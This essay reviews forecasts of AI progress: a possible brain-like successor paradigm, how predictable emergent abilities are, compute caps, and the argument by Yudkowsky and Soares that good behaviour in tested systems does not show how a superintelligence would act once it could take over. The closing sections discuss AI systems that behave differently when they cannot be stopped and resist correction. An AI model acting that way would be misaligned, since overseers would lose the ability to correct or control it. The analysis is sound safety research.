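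Reinforcement learning for reasoning spread faster. The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and within two years developers were using as much compute after pretraining as during it. Forethought thinks this method probably caused the largest single leap in AI performance of the last few years. Small experiments would have predicted its effect poorly, because small models trained this way stop improving at a much lower level than large ones.

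Some people did expect something like it, including Christiano in 2016 and Cotra in 2022. Both relied on general arguments about what training on human examples could not provide, and neither could predict when the method would start to work.

In each of these cases, the basic method existed for years before it took over, and it succeeded in large part because of more compute. Once it had clearly worked, other developers adopted it within one to five years.

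### The methods that stayed marginal

These examples are all methods that succeeded, so they make obscure methods seem more likely to matter than they are. Plenty of promising ideas never took over, and some had the same early signs.

Capsule networks, for example, were designed to fix known weaknesses of convolutional networks, which have trouble with rotated objects and with how an object's parts fit together. Hooker reports that capsule networks ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and other AI chips. Byrnes also mentions probabilistic programming, in which a program describes how uncertain causes produce data and the computer infers the causes. Like deep learning in 2010, it wins on a few benchmarks and has a few commercial uses and some enthusiastic supporters, but most AI researchers ignore it.

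Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. This held neural networks back for decades. In the 1980s, even most of the special machines that companies and governments built for AI were meant for logic programming, which suited hand-written rules. The programming languages LISP and Prolog also made it easy to write logical expressions and awkward to build a neural network, which must have helped keep the rules-based approach in the mainstream for so long.

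We therefore can't conclude much about a method from its low status. But it's hard to know which of today's neglected methods would succeed on better hardware. As Hooker admits, nobody can rerun history to see whether capsule networks would have succeeded on different chips.

The hardware lottery may now favour transformers. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years. A chip makes economic sense only if people will use it for more than three years, so designers choose operations they are sure developers will still need. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that this could lead the industry to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which current hardware runs less efficiently.

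A successor that needed its own chips would arrive slowly and be fairly easy to notice, because somebody would have to pay for a factory to make them. A successor that ran well on GPUs would avoid that delay, and Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to run on them. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that GPUs move data too slowly to imitate the brain's many long-distance connections, and that matching one brain would take about 5,000 GPUs. The commenter got that figure from a chatbot and hadn't checked it, but the worry about moving data resembles Hooker's explanation for the lost decades of neural networks.

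### How often technology jumps

AI Impacts also looked for sudden jumps across the history of technology, from bridges to explosives, and measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record had been rising by two units a year and then rose by 200 in five years, that rise would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the new record arrived 95 years early.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends and reports that 20 of them had a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Twelve, or 32 per cent, had a jump of at least a century that was also clearly outside any reasonable extrapolation. Ten events produced these larger jumps.

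The researchers chose trends they thought likely to contain jumps, so 32 per cent is a loose upper limit for technology in general. The essay *a prior for technological discontinuities* gives a lower estimate of 4 in 50, or 8 per cent. It counted 12 big jumps among 50 technologies and assumed that a third of them would still qualify after closer study. One person who replied found this estimate reasonable but thought it might still be too high.

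Neither of the AI trends in the study, image recognition and computer chess, had a jump of ten years or more. Chess progress was so smooth that a result four years ahead of the trend stands out. This is some evidence against sudden jumps in AI, but a field can change completely without one, as image recognition did after AlexNet, which was only three to six years ahead of the trend.

The causes of the jumps are more useful for forecasting than their frequency. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains how steady progress on a neglected technology can produce a sudden jump in a record. Until 1957, the fastest way to deliver a bomb across the Atlantic was by plane, at a few hundred knots. Rockets were improving faster than planes, but they didn't count towards this record until they could fly far enough. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its journey, so it needs a speed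 of about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean. Once a missile had that range, the record jumped by about 500 years of progress at the previous rate.

Anyone who had been tracking rockets separately could have predicted the jump. Similarly, when the loss curves of two learning algorithms cross, the weaker method was improving faster before the crossing, but the leading results didn't show it. Engineers, however, could measure a rocket's speed long before it could cross an ocean. If a learning algorithm can do nothing useful until it is nearly finished, researchers will need another way to measure its progress, and nobody has such a measure for brain-like AGI.

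Other jumps came with less warning. In 1957, physicists developed a theory that they took to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986, researchers found a material that superconducted up to around that temperature, and the following year another did so above 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The first material gave one year's warning, and only to people who knew why it was surprising. Specialists had more warning of nuclear weapons, but Grace notes that physicists understood the possibility only when it was already worth a huge effort to pursue.

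She also found that jumps tend to coincide with sharp changes in the rate of progress, as happened in 14 of the 15 trends that had such changes. She calls this a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds, people who see a new AI method jump ahead should expect it to keep improving quickly, and shouldn't wait for a second jump before acting.

### Byrnes's forecast

Byrnes's forecast starts when a new kind of AI first does something that seems clearly relevant to AGI, such as helping with AI research, opening up a large new market, or just seeming visibly intelligent. He guesses that getting from there to superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of research, and at most about two years of calendar time. At the low end, one training run could pass both points within the same week. He says this will happen in "probably 5 to 25 years", but that nobody really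 knows.

He also expects it to need very little compute. He guesses that an AI could go from random parameters to adult human level with a thousandth of the compute used to train a language model in 2022. This might take many months on one gaming GPU, but he thinks it would take a couple of weeks on ten or so of the H100 chips that AI companies use.

Byrnes's main reason is that brain-like AGI would not have the help that language models get from imitating people. A language model gets much of its ability from human text, so it becomes impressive early, when it may still be a long way from surpassing people. Brain-like AGI would have to reach human understanding through its own learning, as deaf children in Nicaragua created a full sign language when nobody had one to teach them. Byrnes argues that a system that can do that should be able to keep going past human level with little extra research.

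He compares this to AlphaZero. Building a program that could learn Go from scratch to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but making it much better than any human then took little more than further training.

Byrnes also can't think of anything that would keep a brain-like system between impressive and superhuman for long. Its developers could give it more neurons, run it faster, or copy it and let the copies share what they learn. Christiano has argued that engineers would use such advantages earlier, to make up for a system's other weaknesses, so the advantages wouldn't produce a sudden leap at human level. Byrnes answers that something must still limit the pace of progress, and he doesn't see what could keep limiting it through hundreds of person-years of experiments. If developers got stuck, they could turn to some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which would become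 much more useful once somebody understood the main idea.

In his essay on language models, Byrnes says he thinks better learning algorithms have made these models less than ten times more efficient since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year, excluding the transformer itself and the correct balance of model size and data. He attributes the rest of the gains to other sources, such as better data. Many people believe instead that a long series of better algorithms made language models vastly more efficient. If every new paradigm needed such a series, a new one would also take thousands of person-years to mature.

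He checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks and costs $73 to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2 did. He suggests how the saving might break down:

- Cheaper hardware, a factor of 6.
- Better learning algorithms, a factor of 5.
- Software that makes fuller use of the chips, a factor of 2.5.
- Better training data, a factor of 8.

These numbers multiply to 600, but Byrnes picked them because they were plausible and didn't measure them. He says that he has never trained a language model and that the analogy isn't very strong evidence.

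Even if Byrnes's figures are right, it took five years to get from the first large language models to GPT-4, and neither was a superintelligence. If better algorithms contributed little, then most of that time went on building data centres, collecting data and training people. Byrnes answers that brain-like AGI would need hardly any compute and no large body of text. His forecast of a fast takeover therefore depends heavily on his estimate of how much compute such an AGI would need, which rests on his opinions about what the brain computes.

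Byrnes contrasts his estimate with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models automate AI research. He reads it as requiring millions of person-years of research to cross the same gap. Both forecasts have AI transforming the world within months or a couple of years, but for opposite reasons. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the growth of an AI's intelligence as the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so. In *AI 2027* the difficulty is high and vast numbers of automated researchers overcome it, whereas Byrnes expects the difficulty to be low. Fifteen people could do 30 person-years of work in two years, but doing a million person-years of work in one year would take the equivalent of a million researchers.

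### Greenblatt's replies

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt answered Byrnes in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He accepts that a very different paradigm might arrive, though he is less confident than Byrnes that it would be brain-like. He mainly disputes that it would go from useless to superhuman as quickly as Byrnes expects.

Greenblatt expects developers to have a weaker version of any new method before they have a complete one. They could combine the weaker version with language models or train it on human data. For example, they might modify a brain-like learner so that it could use 10²⁶ operations' worth of imitation training, far more than any person gets. Either way, they would have something useful sooner and at a lower level of ability, so progress would look more like a bend in the existing trend than a jump.

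He also doubts that a simple idea is quick to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain most of what matters in a modern language model, but researchers took many years to work that out. He expects an early brain-like system to need perhaps 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning to match top experts, and he expects that making the algorithm as efficient as the brain would take considerable time. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, somebody would use a much larger cluster to train a system that could automate big chunks of AI research.

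Greenblatt also reads the history of Go differently. Programs took many years to go from weak amateur to world champion, and they made much of that progress using human games and human rules of thumb. AlphaGo Zero, a close relative of AlphaZero, did go from roughly the level of the thousandth-best player to somewhat above the best in about 25 hours. But Greenblatt notes that comparing moments within one training run can make progress look misleadingly fast. He estimates that a system far better than any human needs 30 to 300 times as much compute as one at the level of a skilled amateur, if developers design each system properly for the amount of compute it uses.

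How long that would take depends on how much compute the first human-level system needs. If it needed ten chips, a company could find 3,000 for the next system immediately, and the 300-fold increase in Greenblatt's estimate would cause little delay. If it already filled the largest data centre in the world, the same increase would take about four years at the recent growth rate of training compute, roughly fourfold a year.

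Byrnes doubts that imitation would help, and says that even if it did, the result would be no better than a language model. He counts his 30 person-years from when the new method first does something impressive that language models can't. This makes his forecast easier to defend but less bold, because the bar for an impressive result rises as language models improve. The new method's first impressive result will therefore come closer to superintelligence, even if the method has been improving slowly for years.

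He also suggested comparing language models to the Go programs before AlphaGo, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt pointed out that this analogy implies a different future from the one Byrnes predicts. If it held, language models would already be doing a large share of human work, and the new method would overtake them over a year or two using vast computing resources. Byrnes instead expects a small group to produce a superintelligence in a world much like today's.

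Another commenter suggested that the brain's algorithm might contain about 20 separate innovations. With only a few of them, developers might have an AGI that was extremely expensive to run or only about as capable as an unskilled worker, and finding the rest could take years. Byrnes replied that a system missing any of the important parts wouldn't be impressive at all. The history of image recognition fits the commenter's view slightly better, since deep networks won small contests for three years before winning a major one, and took another three to match a skilled human. But those networks learned from labels supplied by people, and Byrnes's forecast is about a learner that doesn't have such labels.

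### What would count as a warning

If Greenblatt is right, outsiders should get at least a year of obvious warning. A new method would first succeed on a large cluster, probably as part of a system that also used a language model. It would raise scores on ordinary benchmarks, and the company that developed it would have a strong incentive to sell it. The danger is that people would mistake it for another improvement to language models and assume that their existing safety tests still worked.

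In Byrnes's scenario, most of those signs are missing. Training is cheap, so the developers don't need early revenue to buy more chips and can spend their time improving the system instead of preparing it for customers. He doubts that even the company itself will use it much. Tests of its abilities would also be less reliable than tests of a frozen model, because a system that keeps learning could fail a test and later work out how to do the task.

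The remaining signs would appear where few people look. Byrnes thinks progress towards a new paradigm depends on researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their results and code. One sign would be a method that wins small contests, as Schmidhuber's networks did. Another would be a convincing theory of how the cortex learns, since Byrnes thinks a complete one would let people build a working copy. But probabilistic programming and capsule networks also had promising results, so someone who raised the alarm about every promising method would usually be wrong.

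Safety research could start before anyone knows which method will win. Byrnes argues that researchers should develop alignment methods for a brain-like system, and plans for testing it in isolation, while the approach still seems irrelevant. They can begin by studying brains. This work would be wasted if he is wrong about the paradigm, but in his scenario there would be no time to do it after the first clear sign that he was right.

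### Limits on training compute

Some proposals to slow the development of dangerous AI would cap the compute used in any one training run. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that sets the cap at 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 used. The agreement would also restrict research on algorithms, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year.

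Forethought thinks this rate may be too high for a world with a cap. If most past progress came from methods that work better at larger scale, a cap would also keep researchers from benefiting from those methods or even noticing them, so the restrictions on research would be less necessary. For the same reason, Forethought is sceptical of another plan, *AI 2040*, which would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ operations to 10³² by 2035 while slowing progress in algorithms.

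That reasoning applies only to successors that need a lot of compute. Another comment on Byrnes's essay puts the compute of a human lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. A system that needed 1,000 times that amount, which is Greenblatt's figure, would use 3 × 10²⁶, or 300 times the cap. An algorithm as efficient as the brain would fit under the cap, and by the comment's estimate, such a run would have cost only about $200,000 in 2025. Byrnes's own guess is a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, which is about 2 × 10²², or one-fiftieth of the cap.

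A cap could therefore stop or delay the first version of the system Greenblatt expects but have no effect on the one Byrnes expects. Even in Greenblatt's case, the cap would stop working once researchers had made the method 300 times more efficient. Setting the cap low enough to catch Byrnes's system would mean policing anyone who ran ten H100s at full speed for about three weeks. Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups worldwide could train a superintelligence once the method was known, so knowing where the large data centres are would help governments only slightly.

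The alternative would be to restrict the research itself, which Byrnes considers so unlikely that it's hardly worth discussing. He is more worried that campaigns against language models will help the people who want to replace them. Researchers working on new paradigms often describe their methods as more controllable or robust, and he thinks most of them believe it. A cap on large training runs could have a similar effect by giving researchers a reason to look for methods that work below it.

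## Can the abilities of large models be predicted from small ones?

Even if developers never replace today's learning algorithm, larger models could still surprise them. In the simplest case, a series of models have the same design and kind of training data, and differ only in training compute. Scaling laws let developers forecast a large model's loss from the smaller ones, but it is much harder to forecast whether the large model will be able to solve a particular kind of problem.

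### Why loss is easier to predict

Loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, which draw on many different skills. Suppose a model has 10,000 skills to learn, and each lowers the loss by a tiny amount. If the model learned each skill suddenly, but at different times, the loss would still fall smoothly. The score on a test of one skill, however, would stay flat for a long time and then jump.

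Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, reproduced this on a small scale. They trained a one-layer transformer on a task with 16 outputs, each of which depended on three of 16 inputs that the network had to identify. Its total loss stayed level for long stretches, then dropped sharply when it learned another output. These steps are easy to see because there were only 16 things to learn, whereas a language model has so many that the steps would blur into a smooth curve.

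Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that scaling laws for loss hold down to four million parameters, but only if researchers tune each model's settings, such as the learning rate, very thoroughly. Many researchers had concluded that the laws are unreliable below about 100 million parameters. When the team tried four combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law at all. With 256 combinations, a law fitted to models of 4 to 34 million parameters predicted the loss of a 268-million-parameter model well.

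Forecasts further from the data were unreliable. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to several independent samples of runs, the curves agreed near the data but spread widely beyond it. The far end of each curve depends on the irreducible loss, which can't be estimated from small models because their losses are too far above it.

Loss is also a good guide to which of two models is more capable if both learned from the same data. Earlier work that Lourie and colleagues rely on found that such models have similar abilities at equal loss, even if their architectures differ. But developers can't use a predicted loss to infer what a model will be able to do if no earlier model has reached that loss.

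### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, so that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) lists some of their examples: multi-digit arithmetic, unscrambling words, and answering questions in Persian. On each task, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then improved rapidly. Also in 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues argued that dangerous abilities might appear just as suddenly.

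In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps might come from how researchers scored the tests. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument, accuracy can jump while the probability a model gives to the right answer improves smoothly. According to Shah and colleagues, most of the possible cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, used multiple-choice questions or exact matching, which gives no credit for a nearly right answer. When Schaeffer's team switched to scores that give partial credit, the trends became smoother and easier to predict.

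Simple arithmetic reproduces the effect. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. It then completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | about 0.6% |
| 0.8 | about 11% |
| 0.9 | about 35% |
| 0.99 | about 90% |

On a test of 100 such tasks, the model in the first row would probably solve one or none. Its score would be about the same as that of a model that got only 30 per cent of the steps right, although it is much closer to success. Between the last two rows, a gain of nine percentage points on each step adds about 55 points to the score. If the task had 100 steps, a model with a success rate of 0.99 per step would complete it only about 37 per cent of the time, and it would need a rate of 0.999 to reach 90 per cent.

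Sparse data can make the jump look even sharper. If researchers test only five models across several orders of magnitude of compute, a steep but smooth rise may fall entirely between two of them. Shah and colleagues cite later work by Ruan and colleagues, who accurately predicted some of Wei's examples by combining results from many families of models.

### When the whole task is what matters

A smoother score helps researchers see progress, but it doesn't remove the sudden change in usefulness. If the ten steps make up a computer program or a break-in at a power station, nine correct steps may achieve nothing. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that in many settings that matter for policy, the quantity people care about may itself jump. Shah and colleagues also accept this, and add that researchers often find the smooth measure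 only after they have seen the jump.

In principle, a developer could forecast the accuracy of each step and then calculate the success rate of the whole task, but the calculation magnifies any error in the forecast. If the developer expects 95 per cent accuracy on each step of a ten-step task and the model reaches 90 per cent, the forecast for the whole task is about 60 per cent and the result is about 35 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent, which isn't true of real tasks. A model may notice a mistake and go back, in which case the formula predicts too low a success rate, or it may misread the instructions and get every step wrong.

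Multiple-choice questions cause a different problem. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 will choose it if the three wrong answers have 0.2 each, but not if one of them has 0.45. Predicting accuracy therefore requires knowing both how the probability of the right answer grows and how the model divides the rest among the wrong ones. Schaeffer and colleagues identified this in 2024 as a further reason why scores are hard to predict.

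Some jumps also remain when the metric is continuous. Snell and colleagues scored models by the probability they gave to correct answers on two standard benchmarks, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, and still found a sudden improvement on both. Schaeffer's explanation therefore covers many of the reported jumps, but not all.

### Chance, and changes inside the network

Baherwani and colleagues found jumps of this kind during the training of single models. They studied Pythia, a set of open language models with copies saved at many points in training. They used five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and ten models of each size that started from different random parameters. In one test, the models had to continue a repeated string of numbers. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next.

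The timing varied a lot between models of the same size. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average. The researchers tested simple abilities, mostly with a single prompt, so the results may not carry over to something like planning a long project. But they do show that two models with the same design and amount of training can differ in whether they have an ability.

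A graph with one model at each size can be hard to interpret because training runs of the same size can give different results. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes networks trained to add numbers and then tested on longer sums than they had practised. At many sizes, the results clustered into a high group and a low group. A researcher whose runs all fell in the same group would see steady improvement, while one whose runs moved from the low group to the high group as size increased would report a breakthrough. Averaging over many runs would reduce this noise, but a company that can afford only one run at the largest scale can't do that.

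Baherwani and colleagues compared saved copies of the Pythia models from just before and just after a jump, and found that the inside of the network had changed abruptly as well. Several attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token, had gone from nearly uniform to sharply focused on the tokens that mattered. When the researchers transferred up to 16 of the new patterns into the earlier copy, it could do most of what the later copy could.

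In other cases, performance improves suddenly even though the internal change behind it is gradual. The best-known example is grokking, in which a small network memorises its training examples but fails on new ones, then quickly improves on the new ones after much more training. Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a network that had done this with modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They found that the parts that carried out a general method had been growing steadily while the network was still failing on new sums. Someone who knew what to look for could have predicted the improvement, but the researchers worked out what to look for by studying a network that had already learned the method.

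### How many tasks scale predictably

Forecasts can also fail without sudden jumps. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. As loss fell, performance improved in a simple, regular way on 18 of them (39 per cent). On the others, performance got worse as models grew, improved and then got worse, jumped, was too noisy, or showed no trend.

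The 39 per cent figure depends on what counts as predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho looked for a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so a task with a smooth S-shaped curve would count as irregular. They did this because such curves are hard to extrapolate from their flat early part, which is often all a forecaster has.

Small differences in procedure also changed the trends. Results on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in the study by Gadre and colleagues, which used fewer answer choices, but followed a clean curve in another study. The second study found no trend on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. A trend found in one laboratory may not hold in another, even on the same test.

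Average scores are much easier to predict than scores on single tasks, because the irregularities of single tasks partly cancel out, much as they do in the loss. Gadre and colleagues predicted a model's average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of the compute needed to train it. Owen (2024), cited by Shah and colleagues, extrapolated scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU across a tenfold increase in compute with errors of up to 20 points. That is accurate enough to show that the next model will be better overall, but a model that scores 70 per cent could be useful for quite different things from one that scores 50.

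### Forecasting an ability before it appears

An ability is hardest to predict when no existing model has it, because every model in the series scores about zero and there is no trend to extend. Snell and colleagues got around this by fine-tuning small models on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models start to succeed at a higher loss than models that only see a few examples in their prompt, and more fine-tuning data raises that threshold further. The researchers fitted a curve to this relationship and extended it back to almost no data to estimate how low a model's loss must be before it can do the task without fine-tuning.

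They fitted the curve to partly trained copies of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 billion and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the estimate was close to the point where models actually began to succeed. They then removed the most capable copies to test how early the method would have worked. On MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it could predict success at up to about four times the compute used for the best remaining copy. On CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a grammar test, it could do so only up to about twice that copy's compute.

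Another approach is to give the models hints. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) tests three kinds. Two show the model part of a worked solution, either its beginning or a version with some of the words hidden. In the third, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each token. Small models that score close to zero without help solve some problems with a hint, so researchers have a trend to extrapolate.

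The idea depends on a regularity in the results: a larger hint raises accuracy in much the same way as more compute does. Leaving out the terms for a floor and a ceiling, the formula is

accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃).

Here C is the logarithm of compute, H is the size of the hint, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The three β's are constants fitted to the data. Because C and H are added together, results from small models with large hints show the shape of the curve that large models should follow without hints. Setting H to zero gives the forecast.

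The main test used Delphi, a series of open models made for studying scaling. Van Adrichem and colleagues used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict how a model trained with 10²³ would do on GSM8K. The larger model solved 25.9 per cent of the problems, within three points of the forecast. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points.

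This is a big improvement on a fourfold range, but it comes from only one benchmark and one large model. The forecast also relied on the version with a stronger model. On this series, forecasts using the two simpler kinds of hint were far off beyond a tenfold increase in compute, one too high and the other too low. Luck also mattered, since the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2 when the researchers used one training run at each size instead of several. Of the five families of models in the study, only Delphi was a true series with a single training recipe.

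### Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity

Shah and colleagues' safety plan doesn't depend on predicting every ability. They assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities will improve fairly smoothly, without large jumps, as compute, data and research effort increase. If they are right, a company can test its safety measures on each generation of models and find the flaws before the next one arrives. It can prepare for the abilities that might appear over the next few increases in scale, and leave those of much more powerful systems for later.

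The assumption is about how capabilities grow with inputs such as research effort, not with time. If AI systems took over AI research, capabilities might increase sharply within months, but the assumption would still hold because research effort would have increased sharply too. Shah and colleagues would then expect to need AI systems to help safety work keep up.

A sudden improvement is acceptable if it is rare, affects only a narrow ability, and doesn't take a model from complete failure to reliable success in a single step. For example, a system that suddenly became good at finding software flaws might still plan too poorly to carry out a whole attack.

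They argue that general capability depends on many separate problems, which thousands of researchers are working on. If all of them must be solved, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If progress on one can make up for a lack of progress on another, overall capability is a sum of many contributions, and a jump in one has a limited effect on the total. This agrees with the evidence on averages, and with Grace and colleagues' finding that jumps have been rare in the history of technology.

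Shah and colleagues also searched for cases in which a model jumped from chance to above 90 per cent on a single task, and found only a few. GPT-3 made such a jump on a set of math word problems, and GPT-4 made one on Hindsight Neglect, a test its designers chose because it misled larger models. Both jumps came with an increase in compute of roughly tenfold or more, which is unusual between one model and the next.

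But 90 per cent is a high threshold for calling a system dangerous. Shah and colleagues choose it because the harms they worry about require complex plans, which an unreliable system would fail to carry out. That reasoning is weaker when failed attempts take little effort and nobody notices them. A system that succeeds one time in ten has about an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. Average accuracy may not even show which systems to worry about. When van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven weak models on difficult exam questions, the ranking by average accuracy was almost unrelated to the ranking by success within 50 attempts.

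New ways of using a model could also make its abilities jump without any change in scale. Asking models to reason in writing, for instance, only began to help once they were large enough. Shah and colleagues warn that if outsiders found a technique like this that worked on a widely used model, many people would suddenly gain access to abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

The assumption that capabilities will improve gradually is separate from the assumption that the learning algorithm will stay the same. Capabilities could jump suddenly under the same algorithm, as Wei and colleagues feared, or keep improving gradually under a new one if it started out only slightly better than the old. Shah and colleagues accept that a radically different training technique within their paradigm might start well above the existing trend, though they think this is unlikely. If the paradigm changed,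 the history of gradual progress might no longer apply.

### How far ahead the forecasts reach

The range of a forecast depends heavily on what it is about.

| What researchers predicted | How far ahead | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of small, well-tuned models (Lourie and colleagues, 2026) | 8 times the model size | good, but unreliable much further out |
| Average error over 17 tasks (Gadre and colleagues) | 20 times the compute | within 1 point |
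| Scores on two broad benchmarks (Owen) | 10 times the compute | errors of up to 20 points |
| When a single ability will appear (Snell and colleagues) | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute | close on four benchmarks |
| Accuracy on GSM8K, using hints (van Adrichem and colleagues) | 1,000 times the compute | within 3 points, for one model |

OpenAI also predicted some of GPT-4's abilities from models with a thousandth of its compute, but only on problems that the smaller models could sometimes solve. Snell and colleagues think their own fourfold range falls far short of what high-stakes decisions may require.

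If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, a range of 1.9 to 4.3 times gives roughly six months to a year of warning. A thousandfold range would give about five years. But developers would change much more than the amount of compute in five years, and every forecast in the table depends on the algorithm staying the same. Developers also keep changing their training data, and models trained on different data may have different abilities even at the same loss.

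The abilities of a superintelligence are also harder to predict because both methods need correct answers. To use hints, researchers need a correct solution to every problem on the test, and van Adrichem and colleagues expect it to become harder to build tests that have such solutions and that models can't already pass. Fine-tuning needs correct examples. Nobody can supply either for a task that is beyond every person and every existing AI system, so these methods can't predict when a model will first be able to do it.

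## Does good behaviour in weaker systems predict good behaviour in a superintelligence?

A developer who correctly forecast every ability of the next model might still not know how the model would use them. Companies test current systems before release, and hundreds of millions of people then use them, which provides plenty of evidence about how they behave. But in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that none of this evidence properly tests a superintelligence, even one produced by the same learning algorithm. They restated the argument in an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*.

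### The critical threshold

Past some level of capability, people could no longer stop or correct an AI system with harmful aims. Yudkowsky and Soares call the period leading up to this critical threshold "Before" and the period that follows it "After". Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers can safely test only a system that they could still stop or correct if it misbehaved.
2. A system's conduct may depend on whether anyone could stop or correct it.
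3. The first system past the threshold will therefore have an option that no tested system had, and good conduct in the tests doesn't show whether it would take that option.
4. If it does take it, people won't get a chance to learn from the mistake and try again.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a co-worker called Bob. To test whether Bob would be a safe dictator of the country, someone could first make him mock dictator of a town. But the townspeople would be watching and could remove him. A real dictator can order the army to intimidate parliament, and Bob's record in the town is a poor guide to whether he would do so. In a later essay, *Irretrievability* (2026), Yudkowsky makes the same point about money. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they would steal a billion, even if they haven't changed at all by the time they get the chance.

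A system might behave well in every test because it never had a realistic way to take over, just as a clerk with no key to the vault never has to decide whether to rob it. This argument doesn't require a new learning algorithm, a sudden jump in ability, or even deception.

But this argument alone shows only that a system that behaves well in tests could still behave badly once it has power. Bob might turn out to be a kind dictator. To conclude that a superintelligence would probably kill everyone, Yudkowsky and Soares also need to show that training is likely to produce harmful aims and that researchers are unlikely to notice them. A review in Lawfare lists three questions the book doesn't settle: how hard it is to align an AI system with human interests, whether a misaligned one would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

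### Faking the opportunity

Researchers could try convincing a weaker system that it could take over, then watch what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that such a test would involve a system weak enough to be fooled and weapons that don't exist. A system that has been told it controls a deadly weapon is in a different position from one that has built the weapon and understands in detail how it works.

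Another approach is to study a system's internal activity and predict what it would do if it had a real opportunity to misbehave. This requires a theory of how the system thinks, and that theory would get its first real test when that opportunity arose. The theory would also have to remain true as the system developed, or as it built successors that worked differently inside.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to physics before Einstein. Newton's mechanics made very accurate predictions for two centuries, and the main signs of trouble were small anomalies, such as a slight drift in Mercury's orbit. But anyone who had relied on Newton's mechanics to send a package at close to the speed of light would have failed.

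The comparison shows that a theory with an excellent record can fail in new conditions, but not how often this happens. One participant in an online discussion of the book gives the counterexample of a machine built in America, which usually works in Australia. The threshold argument alone doesn't show whether going from weak systems to a superintelligence is more like moving a machine to Australia or more like travelling at close to light speed.

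### Learning something and learning enough

Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* uses the phrase "first critical try" for the first attempt at which failure would be fatal. A commenter on *Irretrievability* recalls Paul Christiano objecting that Yudkowsky often equivocated between saying that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and saying that they can't learn anything from experiments before it. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky accepts that researchers will learn something from experiments on weaker systems, but doubts that they will learn enough.

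Yudkowsky's main example is the Mars Observer, a space probe that NASA launched in 1992. Its engineers had the experience of earlier probes, knew the relevant physics, and could test equipment on the ground. They lost contact with it after 330 days in flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that a valve leaked, fuel and oxidiser vapours built up in the pipes over 11 months, and the vapours exploded when the engine restarted. Yudkowsky says the probe would have failed sooner without the preparation, but it failed anyway because no test on Earth had reproduced those 11 months.

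He also warns against relying on a plan to fix mistakes later. The Viking 1 lander could receive new software by radio from Earth. In 1982, an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so the lander could never receive another update. An AI system that resisted correction would have the same problem, because the fault would be in the part people needed to use to fix it.

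These are examples of failure, and nobody can estimate a failure rate from failures alone. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, an essay by an alignment researcher, points out that the book discusses accidents in reactors and spacecraft but never mentions the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that returned safely.

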